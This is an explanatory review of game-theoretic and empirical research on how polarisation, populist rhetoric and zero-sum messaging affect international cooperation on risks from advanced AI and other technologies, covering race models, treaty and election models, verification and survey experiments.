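# How Polarisation and Populist Incentives Affect Collective Action on the Risks of Advanced Technology

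## The problem and its terms

Advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear technology can all do harm far from the country where the trouble starts. Limiting that harm takes cooperation between governments, and often between companies, that are otherwise rivals. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, because all would gain if all contributed, but each has a reason to leave the work to others. Each has that reason because lower catastrophic risk is a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a company that profits when its competitors improve their security but would rather not spend the money itself.

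Many people suspect that domestic politics makes the problem worse. Politicians and firms may benefit from presenting these technologies as contests that one side must lose, which may make cooperation harder. But such cooperation is hard even without divisive politics, as a small example shows.

### A two-country example

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, are building powerful AI systems. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep its safety testing or cut it to move faster. A country that cuts testing loses 1 through accidents and added danger. If only one country cuts testing, it gets ahead and takes 2 from its rival in markets and influence. If both cut it, neither gets ahead. The numbers come from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which uses them in an example about building nuclear weapons. In each cell below, A's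 result comes first.

| | B keeps testing | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps testing** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A cuts testing** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B keeps its testing, A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by cutting it. If B cuts, A gets −2 by keeping and −1 by cutting. So cutting is better for A by 1 in either case, and the same is true for B. Both cut, and each gets −1, when each would have got 0 if both had kept testing. This can happen even if neither government is foolish or malicious. An unenforced promise to keep testing would not help much, because each would still do better by breaking it.

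This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines it by two conditions. Each player does better by defecting (here, cutting) whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

The example is not a zero-sum game, in which one player's gains always equal the other's losses. The two countries' results add up to 0 if both keep testing, −1 if one cuts and −2 if both do. The 2 that passes from one country to the other cancels out, but the loss from cutting does not, because it isn't passed to anyone. A politician who talked only about the 2 would be describing something real but leaving out the loss that makes cooperation worthwhile.

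### How much depends on the payoffs

A race to build advanced AI may not have these payoffs. A catastrophe would also harm the country that won, which can change the structure of the game. Let *p* be the chance that the winner's AI escapes control, *W* the value of winning safely and *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe, with a score of 0 if nobody builds. A country that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is above 0 only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that the threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

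Above the threshold, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If the other is going to build anyway, holding back only gives up the chance of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which each country scores 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A country that races alone scores 2, and its rival scores 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

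In other models too, the outcome depends on the size of the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing course alone. At moderate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

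Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states instead of two firms and assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They find a prisoner's dilemma in only some of the cases they consider. In others, both states pause out of self-interest, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In another, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

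When the risk is very low, there may be no collective action problem. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always play safe earn 59 each, and two who never do earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two unsafe players therefore do worse than two safe ones only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Someone who opposes AI rules because they think the danger is small is disagreeing about the payoffs, not free-riding.

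All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, the effect of hostile rhetoric depends on the type of game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, it should make little difference, since each country does better by cutting safety whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it could matter a great deal, because a leader who persuades the public that the other side will never hold back may move both countries from restraint to racing.

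### Why these technologies raise the problem

The harm crosses borders in all three cases. A pathogen spreads with travellers, and a nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in it. Roussel and colleagues assume that uncontrolled AI would threaten both its developer and the developer's rival.

Restraint also has drawbacks for the party that shows it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that disregarding safety makes it faster and easier to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses a deterrent, and one that restricts dangerous work on pathogens may lose some medical knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and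 18 expert interviews, concludes that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. It also points out that extreme shared risks have led rival powers to cooperate on arms control before.

The three technologies differ most in how easily compliance can be checked. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. This trade-off is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is used throughout the economy. Missiles are fairly easy to tell apart and count. Laboratory biology is harder to check because vaccine and weapons research use much of the same equipment. AI systems are hard to count and, as Rendall and colleagues note, hard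 to assess, because tests of their capabilities are imprecise.

Researchers disagree about how far this rules out an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but think that physical inspection of data centres could often replace them. Katzke and Futerman expect a ban limited to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to be easier to check than limits on AI in general, because a superintelligence project would look unlike ordinary commercial work. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about the long run, when better algorithms may let developers build dangerous systems on widely available hardware.

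### Populism, polarisation and zero-sum claims

Populism, whether left-wing or right-wing, sets a virtuous "people" against a corrupt elite. Destradi and Plagemann (2019), in *Populism and International Relations*, treat it as a "thin" ideology consisting of hostility to elites and the claim that the populist alone represents the people. Populists combine this with a "thicker" ideology such as nationalism, socialism or religious fundamentalism. Other scholars have defined populism as a type of economic policy, as a leader's strategy for winning direct support from unorganised followers, or as a style of performance, so two studies of "populists" may cover different people.

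Polarisation has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Ideological polarisation is growing distance between parties' policy positions, while affective polarisation is growing dislike and distrust between their supporters. Affective polarisation can occur even when the parties' positions do not change.

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that when one group gains, another tends to lose. Surveys measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements expressing this belief. Zero-sum messaging is public argument that presents an issue as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. One example is race framing, which presents AI development as a race between countries, usually the United States and China, that must be won. People can send such messages without holding the belief. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some American promoters of race framing are sincere and that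 others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

These things often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A populist may not be a nationalist. Left-wing populists usually oppose ethno-nationalism, as Destradi and Plagemann observe, and those in Latin America have tended to target transnational capital. An anti-elite campaign could demand stricter rules for technology companies as easily as looser ones.

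People in a polarised country may still agree on a particular issue. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey of February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Even without a breakdown by party, the 2% figure rules out a large group in either main party that wants faster progress. People who agree about the pace may still disagree about the remedy.

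Some contests really are zero-sum. Only one candidate can win a seat, which may be one reason why candidates use zero-sum arguments about matters that are not zero-sum. Military rivalry can also come close. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. If ψ equals 1, the two countries' scores always add up to zero, and no change in capabilities could make both more secure. But the formula leaves out the chance of a disaster that ruins both countries, which both would gain from reducing. The accuracy of zero-sum messaging therefore depends on how much of the issue is rivalry and how much is shared danger.

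### The claim in four steps

The argument that divisive politics obstructs cooperation on these risks makes four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Divisive messages, whether populist or zero-sum, bring rewards such as votes, money or favourable rules.
2. Politicians and firms use the messages for that reason.
3. Their use changes policy and commitments.
4. Coordination fails as a result.

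Evidence for one step does not prove the next. A message may do well in a survey experiment but never appear in a campaign because candidates doubt it works or their donors dislike it. Politicians may also use a message because they believe it, even if it gains them nothing.

A government's policy can also differ from its rhetoric. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Destradi and Plagemann found considerable continuity in the substance of India's foreign policy under the populist prime minister Narendra Modi.

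Domestic messages could plausibly lead to failed agreements, because international bargaining is a two-level game, in which each negotiator must also satisfy voters and lawmakers at home. This route seems most direct for a weak treaty, one without effective enforcement, because compliance then depends on who holds office. Turnover, the replacement of a governing party by its rival, can undo such a commitment, and it can undo domestic rules too. Grey and Segerie cite Trump's cancellation of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government. But a new government may drop a rule because it thinks the rule is bad policy. To blame divisive messaging, one would have to show that the rule would probably have survived without that messaging.

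### Rival explanations

Coordination could also fail for reasons that have little to do with what politicians say. Three stand out.

**Real security competition.** States may race because they have grounds to fear each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how two countries can get stuck in this way, using a model that leaves out domestic politics. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. They may also accelerate when the risks exceed the benefits, but cooperation is then more stable.

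**Commercial interest.** A company may resist safety rules because they cost money or delay a product. Grey and Segerie add that shareholders may press even a well-meaning company to cut corners once a competitor pulls ahead. This explanation overlaps with the four-step claim because firms may pay for zero-sum messaging to protect their profits. The two explanations differ when a company gets its way by quiet lobbying, or would have cut safety regardless of public messaging.

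**The difficulty of verification.** Two governments that both want an agreement, and whose voters would welcome it, may still refuse to sign if neither can check what the other is doing.

These explanations can be partly distinguished because they imply different patterns. If divisive politics is the main obstacle, cooperation should tend to fall when populists take office or polarisation rises, and recover when populists leave or polarisation subsides. If the main obstacle is security competition or the difficulty of verification, a change of government should matter much less, and countries without competitive elections should have the same trouble cooperating. The causes can also reinforce one another. When neither side can inspect the other's laboratories or data centres, politicians' accusations of cheating are hard to refute.

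## Formal models of elections, polarisation and treaties

The two-country testing game treated each country as a single decision-maker. A real government can lose office, its legislature can reject an agreement it has signed, and its successor can undo the agreement. Economists and political scientists have included these features in mathematical models of international agreements, mostly on climate policy, trade or bailouts. Divided politics damages cooperation in some of these models and helps it in others.

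### Why countries contribute too little

Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, starts with *n* countries that each choose how much to contribute to something that benefits them all. Each country's payoff is

*aX* − (*k* + *x*)²/2

Here *x* is the country's own contribution and *X* is the total from all countries. Each country gains *a* from every unit of that total, whoever provides it. The second term is the cost of contributing. Each further unit costs about *k* + *x*, so the total cost rises faster as *x* grows. If *k* is high, even the first unit has a high cost. A negative *k* means that contributing also has some purely local benefit.

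A country acting alone contributes until the next unit costs it as much as it gains. This happens when *k* + *x* equals *a*, so the country contributes *a* − *k*. But each unit also brings *a* to every other country, so it is worth *na* to the group. The countries' combined payoff is highest when each contributes *na* − *k*.

Suppose there are five countries, *a* is 2 and *k* is 1. Acting alone, each contributes 1 and gets a payoff of 8. If all five contributed 9, each would get 40. But if one country cut its contribution to 1 while the other four still contributed 9, it would get 72. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, in which each chooses how much to contribute.

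A treaty among some of the countries helps less than one might expect, because few countries gain by joining. If *m* countries join, the members do best as a group when each contributes *ma* − *k*. Measured in units of *a*², the last country to join loses (*m*² − 1)/2 through extra effort. It gains 2(*m* − 1), half from its own extra contribution and half because the other members raise theirs. With three members, the loss and the gain are both 4. With four, the loss is 7.5 and the gain is 6, so the fourth country does better by staying out. Since many real treaties have far more than three members, economists have looked for benefits of joining that this model leaves out.

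### Adding turnover and polarisation

Harstad models domestic politics with two parties that alternate in office, and assumes that contributions made now bring benefits in the next period. A party gets an extra value *D* from each dollar spent while it governs, because it can direct the money to its own projects and perks. *D* is large when the parties want very different things, so it serves as a measure of polarisation. Today's governing party has a probability *p* of governing in any given later period.

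A dollar given up today costs the governing party 1 + *D*, because it is certainly in office. A dollar given up later costs it only 1 + *pD* on average, because by then the rival may be the one going without. Dividing the later cost by the present one gives

β = (1 + *pD*)/(1 + *D*)

If the parties do not differ (*D* = 0), or the governing party is certain to stay in power (*p* = 1), β is 1 and the governing party treats present and future sacrifices alike. Otherwise β is below 1, and the party prefers that the sacrifice be made later.

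If *p* is 0.5, β is 1.25/1.5, or 0.83, when *D* is 0.5, and 2.5/4, or 0.63, when *D* is 3. If *a* is 100, *k* is 0 and there is no ordinary discounting of future benefits, a government contributes 100/(1 + *D*) and would like later governments to contribute 100/(1 + *pD*).

| Polarisation (*D*) | β | What the government contributes | What it would like successors to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
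| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 67 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 25 | 40 |

The mildly polarised government contributes 17% less than it wants its successors to contribute, and the highly polarised one 37.5% less. When the successors take office, they face the same temptation and also contribute 67 or 25, respectively. Economists call this time inconsistency, where a plan looks right in advance but nobody wants to carry it out when the time comes.

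The parties in this model disagree about how to spend money, which is closer to ideological than to affective polarisation.

### Treaties that bind successors

A government that wants its successors to do more has a reason to sign a treaty that takes effect after the next election. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, Harstad and Kessler (2024) conclude that polarisation and turnover can therefore make governments more willing to join treaties.

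The effect is easiest to see when a treaty fixes each member's contribution regardless of how many others join. The Ramsar Convention on Wetlands is roughly of this kind, since each new member must list at least one protected site. A government with β equal to 1 would gain nothing by joining, because no other country would do more in return. A government with a lower β may join just to bind its successors. In the example above, the mildly polarised government would accept any fixed level up to 93, because 93 and 67 are equally far from its ideal of 80. The highly polarised government would accept up to 55, more than twice the 25 it contributes now.

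But a stronger wish for a treaty does not guarantee a better outcome. The highly polarised country would accept at most 55, which is less than the mildly polarised country contributes without a treaty. Faster turnover would change this. If today's governing party had only a 10% chance of governing later, the highly polarised country would accept up to 129.

The comparison also depends on the definition of polarisation. In Harstad's chapter, polarisation raises the value a party places on a dollar it spends itself, whereas in Harstad and Kessler's paper it lowers the value a party places on a dollar its rival spends. Under the second definition, a rise in polarisation leaves a government's own contribution unchanged and only increases what it wants from its successors, so the wish to bind them clearly helps cooperation.

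### How large the coalition can be

Many treaties are more demanding, in that members agree to do more for one another as the group grows. Harstad and Kessler ask how many countries would join such a treaty if compliance were guaranteed. The answer depends on the spillover, ε, which is the benefit that each other country gets from a contribution, as a fraction of the benefit at home. If ε is 1, the benefit is the same everywhere. Harstad's chapter and the joint paper both print this limit on the number of members:

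*m* ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/ε²)

The formula appears to contain an algebra mistake. With the domestic benefit set at 1, the proof in Harstad and Kessler has (1 + ε)² + β² − 2β − 2ε under a square root, which simplifies to ε² + (1 − β)². The next line replaces β² − 2β with −β², but the two are equal only when β is 0 or 1. Without the mistake, the limit is 2 + √(1 + (1 − β)²/ε²), which allows fewer members.

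| Spillover (ε) | β | Members, printed formula | Members, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 9 | 5 |

The correction does not change the direction of the result. Polarisation can still enlarge a coalition, but only when most of the benefit stays in the contributing country. When every country benefits equally, a coalition can have no more than three members under either formula, however low β is. A larger treaty would then require contributions well above what today's government wants its successors to make, and the advantage of binding them does not make up for the extra burden.

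If countries join a treaty mainly to bind themselves, it need not collapse when one member leaves. Harstad and Kessler wrote in 2025 that this could explain why the Paris climate agreement would survive a US exit.

### Keeping the promise

Countries must also find it worthwhile to comply. Harstad and Kessler assume that if one member breaks the treaty, there is some probability that the rest abandon it and go back to acting alone. Their condition can be worked out for two countries that share the benefit equally and value next period's payoffs at 90% of today's. With no polarisation, the treaty holds if that probability is at least 56%. At a β of 0.83 the minimum falls to 49%, and at 0.63 to 43%. Moderate polarisation makes the treaty more valuable to each government, so each is more afraid of losing it.

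Severe polarisation has the opposite effect. At a β of 0.15 the required probability rises to 76%. Below about 0.11, no threat is enough to stop a government from cheating, because the punishment comes later, when someone else may be in office, and the government cares too little about what happens then.

### Why incumbents may prefer weak treaties

The models so far assume that the treaty does not affect who wins the next election. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) drops that assumption and reaches a much less hopeful result.

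In one model, a government negotiates a treaty that includes a sanction for breaking it. An election follows, and the winner decides whether to comply. A "green" party loses less from complying than the median voter does, and a "brown" party loses more. Suppose the green party loses 3 by complying, the median voter 5 and the brown party 8. Each prefers to comply only if it would lose more from the sanction.

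| Sanction | Green party would | Brown party would | Median voter wants to | Party with an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | comply | comply | comply | neither |
| 6 | comply | break the treaty | comply | green |
| 4 | comply | break the treaty | break the treaty | brown |
| 2 | break the treaty | break the treaty | break the treaty | neither |

A treaty with a sanction of 10 is strong. Both parties would honour it, so voters have no reason to choose between them on this issue. With a sanction of 6, voters want the treaty honoured, and only the green party would do it. With a sanction of 4, voters would rather break the treaty and accept the penalty, and only the brown party would do that. An incumbent from either party can therefore improve its chances of re-election by negotiating a weak treaty, with a sanction of 6 if it is green or 4 if it is brown.

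Battaglini and Harstad find that when re-election matters enough to politicians, the treaty they sign is always weak, even though any treaty worth signing should be strong. Incumbents also promise too much, to compensate for the chance that the next government will not comply. They may sign a treaty when having none would be better.

The same incentive can distort spending on technology. If the sanction is 6, new equipment that cut the brown party's cost of compliance from 8 to 5.5 would lead both parties to comply. A green incumbent would then lose its advantage, so it has a reason not to buy the equipment.

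This model needs some polarisation, because if both parties had identical costs, no sanction could lead one to honour a treaty and the other to break it. Harstad and Kessler also start from polarised parties, yet they find that governments want binding treaties. The findings differ because a government that wants to bind its rival needs a treaty the rival would honour, while one that wants to beat its rival at the polls may do better with a treaty the rival would break. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how much voters care about the issue, and neither model settles that.

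### Opposition at home as a bargaining asset

In the two-level game that the political scientist Robert Putnam described in 1988, a negotiator may get a better deal by truthfully telling the other side that parliament would reject a worse one. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

Harstad uses the example of two countries that must divide a fixed total contribution. If neither faces constraints at home, each provides half. If one country's legislature will accept no more than 40%, the other country provides 60%, as long as its own legislature agrees. If neither legislature will accept more than 40%, there is no deal, even though both negotiators want one. Opposition at home can therefore reduce a country's contribution while making an agreement less likely.

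Polarisation can also prevent a policy from being introduced. In Harstad's model, two parties must both agree to introduce or repeal a policy, whose future benefit could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the reluctant party puts the cost at 0.6, and next year's payoffs count 90% as much as this year's. If the other party puts the cost at 0.5, the reluctant party accepts the policy when its benefit today is just over 0.60. If the other party is keener and puts the cost at 0.1, the reluctant party requires a benefit of about 0.71, because it worries that the keener party would refuse to repeal the policy if it turned out badly.

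The same difficulty makes a policy hard to undo once it is in place. A country whose parties must agree before it can leave a treaty is a more reliable partner than one whose leader can withdraw at will. Harstad suggests this is one reason democracies sign more treaties than other countries.

### When the threat of losing office helps or wrecks talks

A new government can reopen a deal years after ratification. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) models a foreign government that offers concessions to a domestic one in return for joining a project. An election follows, and the winner may try to renegotiate from the existing terms.

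Renegotiation works only if the threat to leave is credible. Suppose the project is worth 2 to the foreign government and the current concession is 0.5. A new domestic government that loses 1 from the project is worse off inside the deal than outside it, so it can credibly threaten to quit and might get a concession as high as 2. A friendlier government that loses only 0.3 is better off staying, so it could not credibly threaten to quit and the concession would remain at 0.5. A government that loses 3 would leave, since the foreign government would concede at most 2. Voters who want a better deal may therefore prefer a fairly hostile leader, but they risk losing the deal altogether.

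A generous deal before the election makes voters less willing to take that risk, so it helps the friendlier party. If that party is in office, it and the foreign government both benefit from generous terms, and when the election is near they may sign a deal that does the two of them more immediate harm than good. A good deal would make voters less inclined to keep a hostile incumbent, so near an election such an incumbent may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides, even though it would have signed the same deal earlier in its term.

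Some evidence suggests that elections matter in these ways. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund demanded milder labour-market reforms for loans negotiated within six months of an election. Harstad cites a study finding that upcoming national elections make international agreements less likely. The model allows for both patterns, depending on who is in office, so neither finding tests it closely.

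The model can also produce the opposite of Schelling's conjecture. As an opposition party becomes more extreme, it may become less electable. The foreign government then has less reason to worry that the party will win, and may offer the incumbent smaller concessions.

Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, find that the conjecture depends on how voters judge their leaders. In their numerical example, a foreign country can ask for a third or two-thirds of the largest possible concession. A dovish leader would gain from either deal, but a hawk would gain only from the smaller one. If the larger concession is already in force, a newly elected hawk can threaten to walk out and bargain it down to nothing. A dove could not make that threat credibly, because everyone knows a dove would rather stay in the deal.

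Voters who think ahead have a reason to choose a hawk only while the existing deal is bad, so a hawk in office may accept worse terms before an election than a dove would. Voters who judge leaders on past results would not reward this. Melnick and Smith use the Iran nuclear deal to illustrate these two ways of judging leaders.

These results make it hard to predict how a hostile politician will affect an agreement, because the effect depends largely on whether the politician is in office or in opposition, when the next election is, and whether voters judge politicians on past performance or on expected future performance.

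### Leaders who gain from dividing opinion

All these models take political divisions as given. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks when leaders would want to create them.

In Kunievsky's model, a ruling elite chooses between two policies in each period and needs majority support for its choice. Its preferred policy can change between periods. The elite can shift public opinion at a cost, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. If 80% of the public supports the current policy, an elite that later wants the other one must change the minds of 30% of the public, whereas if opinion is evenly split, it needs to change almost none. An elite that is unsure what it will want next therefore gains from keeping the public close to 50–50. Whenever it shifts opinion, it leaves the public at least as evenly divided as before. Kunievsky expects AI to make persuasion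 cheaper, which in the model speeds up the move towards an even split.

Competition can weaken the effect. When two opposed elites take turns in power, the rival can easily win over an evenly divided public as well. Each elite may therefore prefer to build a solid majority that is too expensive for the other to overturn. Cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce polarisation, depending on the circumstances.

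Polarisation here means an even split of opinion on one question. This is distinct from hostility, and either can occur without the other. The model does not require a selfish elite, since it works the same way for a government that only wants to be free to adopt the best policy as circumstances change. It gives a reason why a ruling group might benefit from disagreement, but it does not show that any government has caused disagreement for this reason.

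### How well the models fit AI

The limit of three members may matter less for AI than for climate change. If only the United States and China need to join, a treaty between them would be within the limit. Getting both to comply would then be a bigger problem than getting enough countries to join.

The case for binding one's successors applies to only one of the two countries, however. China's ruling party does not face competitive elections, and as Harstad points out, a ruler certain to stay in power has a β of 1. China would need the usual reason to sign, that the other side does more in return. The large spillover also weakens the case. Lowering the risk of AI escaping human control would benefit every country, so ε is near 1, and at that level polarisation adds no members to a demanding treaty. Rules against domestic fraud or accidents have smaller spillovers and fit the argument better.

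Harstad's payoff formula leaves out the race between countries. A country pays for its contribution but does not fall behind the others by making it, and its best choice is the same whatever they do. The model therefore cannot represent trust dilemmas, in which each country would hold back from racing if it expected the other to do the same. It also adds contributions together, so extra care in one country makes up for carelessness in another. This works for greenhouse gases but may not for AI, if a single badly controlled system could cause a catastrophe.

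Private developers are another difficulty, because *D* measures the value of directing public money, while much of the cost of AI safety rules would fall on companies. Harstad models lobbying by companies separately. If everyone who bears the cost of a policy is organised and none of the people who benefit are, the government behaves as if the benefit were half its true size. A well-organised industry may also choose not to invest in cheaper ways of complying, because lower costs would lead the government to set stricter rules. A treaty that fixed the rules in advance would remove that reason. AI companies might hold back on safety research for the same reason, though some of it also improves their products, which the model does not account for.

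Poor monitoring weakens nearly all the hopeful results. A treaty that relies on the threat of collapse to deter cheating needs a good chance that cheating will be detected, and much AI development is hard to observe from outside. Weak monitoring can also turn a strong treaty into a weak one. In the example with the green and brown parties, a sanction of 10 with a 60% chance of detection carries the same expected penalty as a certain sanction of 6, which is too low to make the brown party comply.

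The speed of AI development may matter as much. Binding successors is most attractive when the obligations start later, and the threat of punishment works only if there is a later period in which to carry it out. If one country could gain a lasting lead in AI before the next election, binding successors would be much less attractive and the threat of punishment much less effective.

None of the treaty models includes political messages. In these models, voters know what the parties want and what a deal would bring, so a politician cannot gain by describing a shared danger as a contest with a foreign rival. If such messages win votes in practice, leaders could have a reason to reject agreements that would benefit both countries and that an informed public would support.

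## Whether populist and zero-sum messages are rewarded

A politician who presents AI as a contest with China, or as a way for billionaires to get rich at workers' expense, needs an audience that finds that believable. Surveys give some idea of how many people already think this way, but experiments are needed to show whether the message wins votes. In those experiments, populist language does less well than the success of populist politicians might suggest.

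### Who thinks in zero-sum terms

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. They asked how far people agreed with four claims:

- When one ethnic group gets richer, other groups generally pay for it.
- When non-citizens do better economically, citizens generally lose out.
- When one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less.
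- When one income class becomes wealthier, other classes usually lose.

A person's response to any one of these four claims may reflect party politics more than a general outlook. For example, a left-wing respondent might agree with the claim about income classes but disagree with the one about non-citizens. Chinoy and colleagues therefore combined the four answers into an index from 0 to 1, giving each a similar weight. People who agreed with one claim tended to agree with the others, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.57. The claim about income classes drew the most agreement. People were more likely to answer "neither agree nor disagree" to the claim about trade, which is the closest of the four to international cooperation.

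People with higher scores were more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor, universal health care, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. Zero-sum beliefs can explain this mix of left-wing and right-wing positions. Someone who thinks the rich gained at the expense of the poor has a reason to tax the rich, and someone who thinks immigrants gain at the expense of citizens has a reason to keep immigrants out. The pattern remained when Chinoy and colleagues controlled for other beliefs, such as trust in other people and the importance of luck for success.

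Democrats scored somewhat higher than Republicans on zero-sum thinking on average, but the two parties' scores overlapped heavily. Democrats thought in more zero-sum terms about ethnicity, trade and income, while Republicans did so about citizenship. The most zero-sum Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to want stricter immigration controls, and the most zero-sum Republicans were less likely than other Republicans to oppose redistribution.

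Family history also predicts the scores. Respondents whose families had moved up the income ranking over the generations were less zero-sum. Immigrants were also less zero-sum, as were their children and grandchildren to a lesser degree. Black respondents had the highest average score of any racial group, and those with enslaved ancestors scored higher than other Black respondents. Respondents were also more zero-sum if they, their parents or their grandparents grew up in counties where slavery was more common in 1860.

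Chinoy and colleagues also used separate data from 72 countries and found less zero-sum thinking among people whose countries grew faster during the first 20 years of their lives. They think slower growth in childhood explains why younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones, according to the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026). These findings are all correlations, and respondents had to estimate how well off their grandparents had been. Still, the findings suggest that many people hold zero-sum beliefs for reasons that predate any recent campaign.

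People who see the world in zero-sum terms might accept a story in which AI helps China at America's expense, or one in which it helps technology companies at everyone else's. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) quotes a focus-group participant from Florida who believed something like the second: "Somebody has to be the have-nots for there to be the haves." A voter who thinks this way may want stricter rules for AI companies, while one who is mainly worried about China may want looser ones. Zero-sum thinking therefore doesn't automatically lead people to support an AI race with China.

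### Populist wording and votes

Populist politicians usually have distinctive policies and language, so researchers cannot tell from an election result which of the two attracted voters. They try to separate the two with conjoint experiments, in which people see pairs of invented candidates whose features vary at random and say which candidate they would choose.

Dai and Kustov (2023), in *The (in)effectiveness of populist rhetoric*, showed 1,004 Americans four pairs of candidates for their own party's nomination to the House of Representatives. The candidates' messages, which the researchers paraphrased from real campaigns, varied in their mix of populist and non-populist language. No populist element had a statistically significant effect, alone or in combination. By contrast, a candidate who took the usual position of the respondent's party on immigration or the economy gained 7 to 8 percentage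 points.

A sample of this size could miss a small effect, but Dai and Kustov's test ruled out an effect as large as 4 points in either direction. Populist language did no better among the 56% of respondents who held populist attitudes.

Results from Germany were more mixed. In *The Populist Marketplace*, Neuner and Wratil (2020) presented voters with invented candidates for the Bundestag. Candidates gained support by proposing to deport many refugees or to tax the rich more heavily. They lost support by opposing the EU or globalisation, though populists often oppose both. The effect of populist priorities depended on which priority a candidate chose, as it did in a later American version of the experiment. *Populism and Vote Choice*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies from ten countries, gives the following effects on support for a candidate, in percentage points. The ranges for Germany come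 from repeated tests.

| Candidate's priority | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overthrow the political elite | −11 to −6 | −1 |
| End the parties' abuse of power | 0 | +6 |
| Fight political corruption | −1 to +1 | +3 |
| Defend citizens' interests | +2 to +4 | +2 |
| Strengthen direct democracy | +3 to +14 | 0 |

Mild criticism of the parties helped American candidates, while a promise to overthrow the elite clearly hurt German ones. Strengthening direct democracy is arguably a policy, so even these experiments do not fully separate populist language from policy.

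The meta-analysis finds that appeals to the people gain a candidate about 5 points and that attacks on elites make no difference on average, though individual estimates for these attacks range from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 22. Messages that combine both elements gain about 4 points, which could decide a close election. That average comes from only ten estimates, and the highest, 31 points, may result from the sample size and how the researchers defined a vote. But a simple average of the other nine is still between 3 and 4 points.

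*Winning Votes and Changing Minds* (Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil, 2025) reports a much larger British experiment, in which populist language slightly lowered a candidate's rating, by 0.06 of a standard deviation compared with neutral language. About 9,000 people rated a candidate whose views they did not know, then read the candidate's argument for or against a policy on one of nine issues and rated the candidate again. The argument was written either in neutral terms or in populist terms that praised the British people and attacked "out-of-touch" or "international" elites. Respondents with strong populist attitudes did not penalise the candidate for populist language.

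On average, the populist arguments were no better than neutral ones at changing people's minds about the issue itself. They were more persuasive among people who already liked the candidate and less persuasive among people who did not. This may be one reason politicians continue to use populist language even though it has little effect on average. It could help a politician who needs to persuade existing supporters to accept a new position, and harm one who needs to win over doubters.

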